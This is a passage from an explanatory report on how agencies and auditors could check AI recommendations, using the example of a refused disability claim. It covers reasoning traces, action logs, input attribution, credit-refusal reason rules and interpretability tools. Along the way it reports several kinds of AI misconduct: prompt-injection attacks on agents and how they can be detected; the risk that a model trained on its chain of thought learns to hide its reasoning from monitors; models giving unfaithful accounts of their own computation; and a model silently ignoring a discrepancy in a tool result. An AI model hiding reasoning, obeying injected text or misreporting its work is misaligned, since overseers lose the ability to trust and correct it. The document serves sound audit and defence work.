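At GSA's public listening session on 14 July 2026, a commenter objected that requiring only summaries could create a false sense of security, and said access to unsummarised traces would be better. Alston & Bird, a law firm, reported the comment without naming the speaker.

The objection is right about summaries. The refused claim shows how an accurate summary could leave out an unresolved question that the full trace would have exposed. OpenAI's conduct also suggests that full traces are useful, since it deployed Astra with extra monitoring of the model's reasoning even though it said this took significant computing resources.

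But unsummarised traces could also give false security. Li and colleagues, for example, asked open-weight models to find security flaws in code and had a jury of three OpenAI models assess the results. They gave the jury the code, the full trace, the final answer and a reference answer. For one of the open-weight models, the jury's verdicts fully matched those of human reviewers in 42% of 59 cases. Labelling every analysis correct would have matched in 53%. Across three models, human reviewers judged 34 analyses incorrect, but the jury labelled only four of those incorrect.

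In one case, a model claimed that hidden null characters in some text would make a program reserve too little memory. The jury unanimously accepted the claim, but the flaw could not occur as described because the functions involved all stop reading at the same null character. Two human experts who labelled the same set of analyses agreed moderately well, so it was possible to assess the material, and a stronger jury might do better. Still, an agency that received thousands of full traces would probably need software to read them, and it would have to test that software too.

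Suppliers have several reasons for withholding traces. OpenAI gave some in 2024, when it introduced o1, its first reasoning model. It wanted to monitor the traces for signs of misbehaviour, so it did not want to train the model to make them presentable. It also did not want users to see the unpolished text. Anthropic (2025) likewise stated in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it had continued to avoid training on the model's chain of thought, another name for the trace. The reason to avoid such training is that a model rewarded for acceptable-looking reasoning might learn to hide the unacceptable part while behaving as before.

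OpenAI also cited competitive advantage, because a rival could train its own model on the traces. This is a good reason not to publish them, but a weaker one for withholding them from an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. A supplier could let the auditor read the trace of a disputed claim on its own premises.

GSA's drafts gave the government ownership of all content that the system generated in performing the contract, so the agency might have owned a trace written about a claim. But a supplier could argue that its traces fell under the June draft's exception for trade secrets. Commenters at the listening session also wanted GSA to exclude metadata and logs from the definition of outputs. An agency that wants access to traces in an appeal would do better to name them in its own contract and specify how long the supplier must keep them.

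### Auditing an agent by its actions

Auditors could instead set the model's account aside and examine what the system received and did. This approach is most attractive for agents, which break a goal into tasks, act through software tools, observe the results and continue, with people checking far less often than the system acts. The auditor would reconstruct the inputs at each step, then examine the tool calls, human approvals and outcomes.

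For many failures, a log that includes the contents of messages is enough. Suppose the integrator lets the assistant write to clinics and close claims. The assistant asks a clinic for a newer medical report, receives an automatic reply giving a new address, and closes the claim for lack of evidence without writing again. The log would show this. The agency could then reopen the claim and have the software block any closure until a person has confirmed that the clinic answered, without needing to know how the model interpreted the automatic reply.

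Reconstructed inputs can also contain evidence that a trace omits. Agents often read text from strangers, and some of it may include instructions meant to hijack them, which is called prompt injection. Syed and colleagues cite a test of 1,054 cases in which such attacks succeeded about a quarter of the time against an agent built on GPT-4, now a very old model. If a letter in the claim file contained a hidden instruction to refuse the claim, the input record would include it even if the trace did not.

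To be useful in this way, the record has to include everything that entered the context, which means the claim file, the standing instructions, the search results, messages from other agents and anything the system remembered from earlier sessions. Syed and colleagues give the example of an agent that recalls a previous user's health data in a new session, which an auditor could not explain from the current file alone. The audit logs in GSA's June draft would have been inadequate because they did not record content.

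Syed and colleagues list approval fatigue among the problems of systems that depend on human review. A logged approval doesn't show whether the caseworker weighed the evidence or clicked through out of fatigue, so the caseworker's own written reasons would help. When agencies use AI to help choose between bidders, federal rules require them to document their independent judgment, and reasoning traces are probably not an acceptable substitute, according to PubK Group, which covers government contracting law.

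The original refusal is harder to explain with this approach. Suppose the log shows that the assistant received the whole file, retrieved the correct rules and called no unusual tools, and that the caseworker approved the result. The auditor can then rule out a missing document or a failed search, and knows that the error arose when the model turned those inputs into a recommendation, but a record of actions can't narrow down the cause any further.

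Ordinary software can already log much of what GSA listed, including any decision that a person made or that followed from a written rule. Integrators have little reason to summarise these records when they could provide them in full.

But the draft also asked for the sources "used in response generation". A log can show that the software gave the model a passage, but not that the passage affected the recommendation. It also can't show what happened at a decision point inside the model, such as whether the date of the medical report outweighed the doctor's findings. A trace or summary may describe that decision correctly, and is worth keeping because it suggests what to test. The auditor would have to change the date and run the claim again to find out whether it affected the recommendation.

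## Can a buyer see which inputs and sources an answer depended on?

A buyer can find out whether an answer depended on a passage by removing or changing the passage and running the system again. Scores that rank all the inputs at once are less dependable. They vary with the method and with the case chosen for comparison, and for complex models they often can't show whether changing an input would change the answer. They work best on small models that use a few named facts, such as the scoring systems US lenders already use to give reasons for refusing credit.

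### Shapley values

Suppose the benefits agency also has a small model that predicts the risk of refusal from whether a required form is missing and whether the claimant's work record is short. Compared with having neither problem, a missing form alone adds 10 percentage points to the risk and a short record alone adds 20. Having both adds 50, because the model adds a further 20 points for the combination. One claimant has both problems, and the agency wants to know how much of the 50 points to attribute to each.

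Lloyd Shapley, a game theorist, worked out in 1953 how to divide a team's winnings among its members. SHAP, a widely used software tool that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, applies the same idea to a model's inputs. It adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes:

- If the form comes first, it adds 10 points, and the work record then adds 40.
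- If the work record comes first, it adds 20 points, and the form then adds 30.

The missing form therefore gets (10 + 30)/2 = 20 points and the short record gets (40 + 20)/2 = 30, which add up to 50. For *n* inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum covers every set *S* of the other inputs. *v*(*S*) is the model's output when the inputs in *S* have this claimant's values and the rest have values from a comparison case, called the baseline. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

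The baseline here was a claimant with a complete form and a long work record. Other baselines give different values for the same claimant and the same model:

| Baseline | Missing form | Short work record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form complete, long record | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Form missing, long record | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Form complete, short record | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| A group of past claimants, all with long records, half with the form missing | 10 | 35 | 45 |

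Every row is correct. If most claimants forget the form, comparing this claimant with typical ones will make the missing form look unimportant, even though this claimant could easily have supplied it. An integrator that chose the baseline after seeing the results could make either problem look like the main one.

A Shapley value also doesn't measure how much the risk would change if the claimant fixed the problem. Supplying the form would cut this claimant's risk by 30 points, from 50 above the original baseline to 20 above it, but the form's Shapley value was only 20. A claimant deciding whether to send the form needs the 30-point figure.

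### Gradient-based scores

Gradient methods calculate how fast the output changes as each input changes slightly. One calculation covers all the inputs, so these methods need much less computation than trying combinations of inputs. But this rate of change, or slope, may be a poor guide to the effect of larger changes. For example, if a predicted risk jumps only when a report becomes a year old, its slope with respect to the report's age is zero at six months.

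Integrated Gradients tries to solve this by averaging the slopes along a straight path from the baseline *b* to the actual case *x*:

score of input *j* = (*x*ⱼ − *b*ⱼ) × average slope for *j* between *b* and *x*

If the risk in the two-fact example followed a smooth formula, 10 × form + 20 × record + 20 × form × record, the method would also give 20 and 30. Plain gradients at the claimant's position would be 30 and 40. In a language model, software calculates the gradients for the list of numbers that represents each token, but points along the path between two tokens usually don't correspond to any real word.

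### What the tests rule out

In image recognition, researchers often display gradient-based scores as a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested such maps by replacing a trained model's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and by separately training models on scrambled labels. A map that explains what a model has learned should change greatly under these conditions. Plain gradients passed the random-weights test, but Guided Backpropagation, a popular method that produces sharp outlines, gave nearly the same map after the higher layers were randomised because it was largely tracing edges in the image.

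A method that fails this test can't be used as evidence of what a model learned. Passing shows only that the method's scores depend on the model in some way, not that they are faithful. An auditor could still use the test by asking the integrator to run its explanation tool on a copy of the assistant with scrambled weights. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) still lists skipping such checks as a common pitfall in interpretability research.

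Methods that pass may disagree with one another. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four real-world datasets. The methods often disagreed about the same prediction, and the data scientists they surveyed often resolved the conflict by ad hoc rules of thumb. Methods can disagree even when none has miscalculated. In the two-fact example, Shapley values split the risk 20 to 30, while deleting one problem at a time gives 30 and 40, because the two calculations measure different things. A single method's ranking therefore can't be treated as *the* explanation unless someone has first said what the ranking should measure.

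Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a stronger result, which the journal *PNAS* published in 2024. It covers methods with two properties, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients:

- *Completeness*: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline.
- *Linearity*: if a model simply adds up separate effects, each input's score depends only on that input's own effect.

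Completeness can mislead even when a model has only one input. Suppose that input is the age of a medical report, and the model predicts a 30% risk of refusal when the report is new or six months old, but 70% when it is seven months old. With a new report as the baseline, completeness requires an age of six months to get a score of zero, because the two risks are equal. An auditor might conclude that the report's age didn't matter, even though one more month would have raised the risk to 70%.

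Bilodeau and colleagues showed that this can happen with any score and any behaviour near the case. If the model could be any of a rich class of functions, which ordinary neural networks can represent, then for every possible score there is a model that gives the input that score and rises as the input increases, and another that gives it the same score and falls. For any test that uses only the scores,

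sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

where sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of detecting that an input matters and specificity is the guaranteed chance of clearing one that doesn't. Tossing a coin already achieves 0.5 + 0.5.

The theorem therefore means that, without further knowledge of the model, nobody can reliably infer from a SHAP score alone whether raising an input would raise the output, or change it at all. It doesn't show that the scores wrongly divide the output's difference from the baseline among the inputs, or that they mislead for every model. For a linear model, they identify each input's effect exactly. Plain gradients, which aren't complete, reliably detect sensitivity to a sufficiently small change.

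An auditor may not need a guarantee, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on trained networks. They used ten networks for each of eight datasets, five of tables (including credit approvals) and three of images. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tables, but no method clearly beat chance on images. The experiments did not include language models, whose inputs resemble images more than tables because they have many small parts that mean little on their own.

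Their alternative is to decide exactly what to ask and then query the model directly. In one calculation, they assumed a model whose output can't change too abruptly and asked whether it reacts to any of ten inputs. About 20,000 runs would detect a real reaction more than 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. That many runs on a long claim file would be expensive, but an auditor who only wants to know whether the date on the medical report mattered can start by running the model with a few different dates.

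### Removing passages from a claim file

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed a way to measure how much an answer depended on each part of a model's context, such as a sentence in the medical report:

1. Software splits the context into sentences.
2. It removes a random selection of them, on average half, and calculates the probability that the model would still write the original answer.
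3. It repeats this with other random selections.
4. It fits a simple equation that predicts the probability from which sentences remained.

The equation is

log-odds of the original answer ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

where *vᵢ* is 1 if sentence *i* remained and 0 if it didn't. The weight *wᵢ* is that sentence's score. The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero, since an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. This keeps the number of runs low. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed only 32 runs for a text of 98 sentences, where calculating exact Shapley values would have required 2⁹⁸ combinations.

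The tests used Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, two small models that are now old, on questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that required several documents, and news summaries. With 32 runs, the method matched or beat the alternatives at finding sentences whose removal made the answer less likely. One alternative used attention weights, the numbers that set how much each token draws on earlier ones. It did nearly as well on Llama but quite poorly on Phi, so a buyer shouldn't accept attention weights as evidence without testing them on the product.

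The method was also good at finding hidden instructions. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted a prompt injection that changed the answer, the method ranked the injected text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. Checking the letters in a claim file for such instructions this way would take little computation.

Random removal also helps when a claim file contains two grounds for refusal, each sufficient alone. Deleting one sentence at a time would miss both, because the remaining ground would still lead to refusal. Random removal leaves out both grounds in about a quarter of the runs, and the answer changes in those runs, so both get positive scores. But the equation only adds up separate effects, so the auditor would learn that both grounds mattered but not that either was enough alone.

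The result also depends on which statement the auditor scores. ContextCite can score a single sentence of the answer, but it keeps the earlier sentences in place. If the assistant's first sentence recommends refusal and the third gives a reason, the third may depend heavily on the first. For the refused claim, the auditor should score the words that state the recommendation. A claim file with half its sentences missing is also unusual, and the model may react to the gaps themselves, so it would be sensible to confirm the highest-scoring sentences with realistic edits, such as changing the date on the report.

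This requires the original context and the probabilities of the answer's tokens, but not the model's weights. If a commercial service withholds the probabilities, the auditor can instead run each version of the file many times and count the refusals, though the result is rougher.

### Citations

A language model's citations are generated text, like the rest of its recommendation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish *corroborative* attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, from *contributive* attribution, which finds the sources that caused the model to write it. Generated citations are usually meant to be corroborative.

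Suppose the rulebook says that renewal claims need a medical report less than a year old, and the assistant refuses a claim because it misreads this as a rule for all claims. An auditor looking for a passage that supports the refusal would find none. Removing passages could show that the refusal depended on the renewal rule, which would lead the auditor to the mistake. Conversely, the assistant might refuse because of something it learned in training and then cite a rulebook passage that happens to justify refusal, in which case the citation would be correct but unfaithful.

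Even by the easier standard of support, generated citations have a poor record:

- Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang had people check four AI search engines in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023). The citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied.
- The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC coordinated a study of about 3,000 answers to news questions from four AI assistants, which they published in October 2025. Journalists found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of them.

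The agency can't predict the assistant's error rate from these figures, because suppliers have since replaced the models in both studies and answering from a fixed rulebook is easier than searching the web. It could measure the rate itself by having caseworkers check a few hundred citations.

Such a check would still miss unfaithful citations, which may be accurate but have little to do with how the model reached its answer. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), Jonas Wallat and colleagues found that up to 57% of citations in their experiment were unfaithful. A supplier could therefore satisfy a contract demand for links and excerpts without showing what the answer depended on. To test a citation, the auditor can remove the cited passage and see whether the recommendation becomes less likely.

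### Reasons for refusing credit

US lenders have long had to give reasons for credit refusals based on scoring models. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to give applicants the specific principal reasons for a refusal, or tell them that they can ask for those reasons. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, according to the text of the rule quoted on BankersOnline, a website for bank staff.

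The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and to include every principal one. The lender must disclose the real factor even if the applicant would not see how it relates to creditworthiness, but need not explain how or why it counted against the applicant. For example, a notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

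No single method of choosing the reasons is compulsory. The commentary describes two, which differ in their baseline. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or furthest below the average of all applicants. With invented figures, the two can point to different factors:

| | Length of residence | Payment history |
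|---|---|---|
| This applicant's points | 10 | 20 |
| Average of applicants at or just above the pass mark | 22 (12 higher) | 38 (18 higher) |
| Average of all applicants | 30 (20 higher) | 35 (15 higher) |

Payment history comes first under one method and length of residence under the other. If a scorecard has ten factors but only four reasons can be given, the choice of method could change which factors the applicant hears about. For a scorecard that adds up points, these gaps equal the Shapley values with the sign reversed, using the chosen group as the baseline. So the regulator already accepts a form of input attribution and tolerates some disagreement between methods.

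The CFPB withdrew two circulars on AI in credit decisions on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) addressed credit decisions based on complex algorithms. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) addressed whether lenders using AI could rely on a checklist of sample reasons that didn't accurately identify the real ones. The withdrawals did not repeal Regulation B or its commentary. The bureau amended Regulation B with effect from 21 July 2026, but Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists changes to other matters, chiefly the removal of liability for policies that are neutral on their face but have discriminatory effects. Lenders that use AI therefore still owe applicants accurate and specific reasons, but they have less official advice on how to find them.

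Bank supervisors haven't filled the gap. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced their guidance on managing the risks of models. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. In November, the OCC issued a framework for its examiners on "super intelligence", its term for AI. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the OCC recognises that opacity can make an outcome harder to explain and that banks' legal duties remain the same, but the framework sets no enforceable requirements.

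Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that the framework does not address models that reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). Regulation B already requires lenders to give a reason. The harder problem is that examiners may be unable to tell whether the reasons on a notice are the real ones, and the framework gives them no test for that.

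Colorado's requirement is easier to check. From January 2027, banks there must show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or an account, and give them a way to correct errors, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). A customer could spot a wrong income figure without any attribution method, but wouldn't learn whether it had affected the decision.

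### Why small models are easier

A credit scorecard suits input attribution because each input is a named fact with a natural range of values. A lender can sensibly ask how the result would change if an applicant had lived at their address for five years, and can calculate the answer. With ten inputs, there are only 1,024 combinations of the applicant's values and the baseline's, so software can compute exact Shapley values. If the model also adds up a separate effect for each input, the Shapley values correctly predict what changing an input would do.

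SHAP also did badly on the small neural networks that Bilodeau and colleagues trained on tabular data, so small size alone isn't enough to make a model's explanations reliable. A lender that wants dependable reasons is better off choosing an additive model from the start than explaining a complicated one afterwards.

The benefits agency could use this design. The language model would read the claim file and extract named facts, such as the date of the medical report and the number of months worked, with the passage that supports each. Written rules or a small additive model would then produce the recommendation from those facts. The auditor could calculate exactly what each fact contributed and check the facts against the file. If the language model had misread the date, the record would show the wrong date. But the recommendation could use only the facts someone had thought to list, and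 a doctor's description of how an hour of lifting affects the worker's back may not fit any of them.

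## Can researchers explain the computation that produced an answer?

Researchers can sometimes find intermediate steps inside a language model that led to its answer, and confirm them by altering a step and checking that the answer changes as predicted. They have done this mostly for short prompts, and even then have explained only part of the computation. Newer methods describe a model's activations in ordinary English and work on much larger models, but the descriptions often contain false statements.

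Removing passages from the claim file can show that the refusal depended on the medical report, but not whether the assistant misread the report's date or applied a time limit meant only for renewals. The integrator would have to fix each error differently, and examining the computation might show which one occurred.

### Neurons and features

Much of a language model's computation happens in neurons, simple units that each add up their inputs and put out a number. An auditor might hope to find one neuron that means "this report is too old". That rarely works, because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition: a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Two neurons, for example, can represent three concepts:

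| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expired document | 1 | 0 |
| Back injury | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Warehouse work | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A value of −0.5 on neuron 1 could mean a back injury or warehouse work, but the values on both neurons together identify the concept. This works only if the concepts rarely occur together. If all three are present, their values on each neuron add up to zero.

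A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few items from a long list:

activation ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is a pattern across the neurons, called a feature, and each *a* is how active that feature is. Training finds the patterns that minimise

squared reconstruction error + *λ* × penalty for active features

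The penalty keeps most of the *a*'s at zero. A larger *λ* leaves fewer features to interpret but usually makes the reconstruction worse.

This formula does not reward features for being understandable to people, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Many features are readable anyway. Researchers label each feature afterwards by reading the texts on which it is most active, so the label may describe something that often appears alongside what the feature responds to. For example, a feature labelled "expired document" might really respond to any date from the previous year.

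Sparse autoencoders describe the model's state at one point, whereas a transcoder imitates a step of the computation. It takes what goes into a layer's neurons and predicts what comes out, using sparse features in between, so researchers can follow how one feature affects another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced Anthropic's version, the cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature can contribute directly to the output of every later layer. This shortened the average path from prompt to answer from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

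The imitation is imperfect. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for a small research model with 18 layers had 10 million features, about 88 of them active on each token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. A transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features, 235 of them active on each token, and an error of 21.7%.

### How an attribution graph works

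An attribution graph maps the features that contributed to one token of output and the connections between them. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, made such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". The method has five steps:

1. *Train a replacement model.* Researchers swap the model's neurons for a cross-layer transcoder. They keep the attention layers, which move information from one token to another.
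2. *Trace one prompt.* Software runs the prompt and holds the attention patterns fixed. It also adds back whatever the transcoder got wrong, as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. The influence of one feature on another is then the first feature's activity times the weight of the connection between them.
3. *Prune the graph.* A short prompt can produce millions of connections. Software keeps those that most affect the output, which typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and lowers the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%.
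4. *Label the features.* Researchers read example texts for each remaining feature and group similar ones by hand. The Dallas graph had groups for "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin".
5. *Intervene in the original model.* Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento".

The last step matters most because the graph describes the replacement, not the original model. Adding the errors back makes their outputs identical on the traced prompt, but the two could still compute those outputs differently. Without that correction, the best replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original 50% of the time. Ameisen and colleagues measured this on prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so that easy cases would not inflate the figure.

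The researchers also suppressed features one at a time and compared the effects on other features with the effects predicted from the graphs. The rank correlation was 0.72, high enough for the graphs to be a useful source of hypotheses. When they compared whole patterns of change, the replacement model was reasonably accurate one layer after an intervention but much less accurate many layers later.

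Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter. Anthropic reported in 2025 that understanding the circuits took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. The disability assistant's input could easily be several thousand words long.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

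Anthropic's researchers chose to study the addition of small numbers because it is one of the simplest things that most language models do well. It also let them check each feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. For 36 + 59, they found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used parallel paths:

- One path worked with rough sizes. It combined a number near 36 with a number near 60 and arrived at a sum near 92.
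- Another path used only the last digits. A feature for "6 plus 9" promoted answers ending in 5.
- Together, "near 92" and "ends in 5" gave 95.

When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 with high confidence. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit was what 9 + 9 would give. But reversing the features for the final 9 produced 91, although 6 + 6 would end in 2. The experiments confirmed that there were separate paths, but not every result was predictable.

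Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, but the graph contained no such procedure. The researchers' explanation is that the model learned to describe addition from people's descriptions in its training data but learned to add by a different process. The disability assistant could likewise describe the steps in the caseworkers' manual after reaching its recommendation in some other way. However, the model doing the addition had answered in one word, with no written working that could have contributed to its answer.

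The "6 plus 9" feature was also active in text that hardly looks like arithmetic. In a list of references, it helped the model predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, because the volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal's founding ended in 9. When researchers replaced it with a "9 plus 9" feature, the model predicted 1998 instead. So a component that researchers identify in one case may help explain others.

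The researchers made mistakes even with sums. They first thought the "6 plus 9" feature represented any sum ending in 5, because they had looked only at example texts. They found the mistake only when they checked the full table of sums, and nobody could draw up a similar table of every possible benefit claim.

### What a graph can miss

The closest published parallel to the refused claim is a set of medical cases. In one, Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a description of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and abnormal liver tests, and asked which one further symptom to ask her about. Its answer was visual disturbances. The graph contained features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never named. When the researchers suppressed those features, the answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder disorder, the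 other diagnosis represented in the graph.

In a less clear case, the model suggested asking a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles about chest pain. The answer would help distinguish heart failure from a blocked artery, but the researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model had compared the two.

The largest gap is attention, because the method holds attention patterns fixed and does not explain how they form. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" mainly to a feature for text that follows "(b)". It did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year, which depended on those attention patterns. The researchers had to search by hand, outside the graph, for features that respond to the correct option. For the same reason, a graph might not show why the disability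 assistant used the time limit for renewals instead of the rule for new claims.

Error nodes can also hide the explanation. In one example, a request to write malware was disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused it. Nearly all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused. A badly scanned medical report might cause a similar problem.

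The graphs also show only active features by default. If the assistant went wrong because a feature for "renewals only" failed to activate, the graph would not include that feature. Researchers can look for such features by comparing two similar prompts, so the auditor would want a comparable claim that the assistant handled correctly.

### Google DeepMind's negative result

Readable features are of little use to an auditor if a simpler method does the same job better. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders helped detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised in ways the detectors had not seen in training.

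The competing method was a linear probe, which is about the simplest detector anyone can train on activations:

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

Here *h* is the activation, and training on labelled examples sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The probe detected harmful requests almost perfectly, even with the new disguises. A detector that used a single sparse-autoencoder feature could not fit its training examples. One that used about 20 features fitted them but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new disguises. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

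Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations. It did worse on the new disguises, which suggests that the reconstructions lost some information the task needed. The team then gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

Other results support this conclusion. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data with known true features, and sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

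The main reply is that sparse autoencoders are for discovery. A probe needs labelled examples, so researchers must already know what to look for, but an autoencoder might reveal a cause that nobody had suspected. Smith and colleagues accept this and still recommend autoencoders for investigating unexplained failures. An autoencoder also helped them notice that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, which a probe could have used to tell them apart. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from simple methods in searches for misleading patterns and poor-quality data. The reply is reasonable, but it needs more cases in which an autoencoder found something that a simpler search would have missed.

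Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes preliminary work on a variant of the tools that averages over a whole conversation turn.

### Putting activations into words

The most important development of 2026 is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It replaces the list of features with ordinary English. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a short description of it. A second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards descriptions that lead to a close match:

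variance explained = 1 − (average squared error / average squared distance from the mean activation)

A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean. The versions for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

In one case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. An event log would have recorded both numbers but not the reason for the difference. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on that earlier result, and an attribution graph supported this account. If the disability assistant ignored a rule it had retrieved, the same two methods might show that it had settled on an answer before retrieving the rule.

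But the descriptions are often wrong in their details. On a prompt about a rabbit and a carrot, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements were more often true when they described general themes rather than specifics, and when they recurred across neighbouring tokens. An auditor can check statements about the text against the claim file, but has no such record for checking statements about the model's internal reasoning.

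Šekrst and Geld argue that the training goal causes the problem, because a description can identify an activation without being true of it, just as a library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents. They worry that a regulator might treat such text as testimony about why a model acted, or assume that the model did nothing wrong because the text doesn't mention it.

There is some evidence that the descriptions do more than identify the activations they came from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description of the model's plan to end a rhyme with "rabbit", replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. The rhyme changed in about half the attempts. This result links the description to the output, but the experiment tested only one part of one description. An auditor would need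 a similar experiment for each statement that mattered.

### Do the descriptions explain behaviour?

For the refused claim, the auditor mainly wants to know what would have changed the result. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied a similar question using Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. They showed it 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answers marked by a black square, then one with a wrong answer marked. When the model got that question wrong, a judge used the autoencoder's description of the model's activations to decide whether the square had caused the error. The judge's accuracy improved early in the autoencoder's training, but neither longer training nor a better design raised it further. Extra training that rewarded true statements did make the descriptions more accurate about the text.

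Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used mistakes that arose naturally. In one, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two of the program's values from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in one of 30. They collected many such cases and asked another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Claude worked either from the transcript alone or with help from one of three tools: sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders or activation oracles.

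None of the tools improved the predictions. The descriptions usually included both the edited detail and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The natural language autoencoder's output identified the edit as the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The tools had done better in earlier tests on models that researchers had given a hidden trait, so success there may not carry over to ordinary errors. The test covered only Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-8B, and tools for larger models might do better.

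The third tool is the activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations (*Activation Oracles*, 2025). An auditor could conveniently ask one whether the assistant had treated the medical report as out of date, but the question itself suggests an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording could shift their oracles' scores by 10%, and *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an oracle may often answer even when its confidence is low.

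In their own investigations, Karvonen and colleagues edited the prompt and ran the model again, with an AI agent choosing the edits. A complete investigation cost about $1 to $2. The auditor should start with this method to find out whether a newer medical report would have changed the recommendation.

### Models covered and costs

Researchers have applied these methods to far larger models than they could a few years ago, but mostly inside the companies that own them:

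| Method | Largest models covered | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
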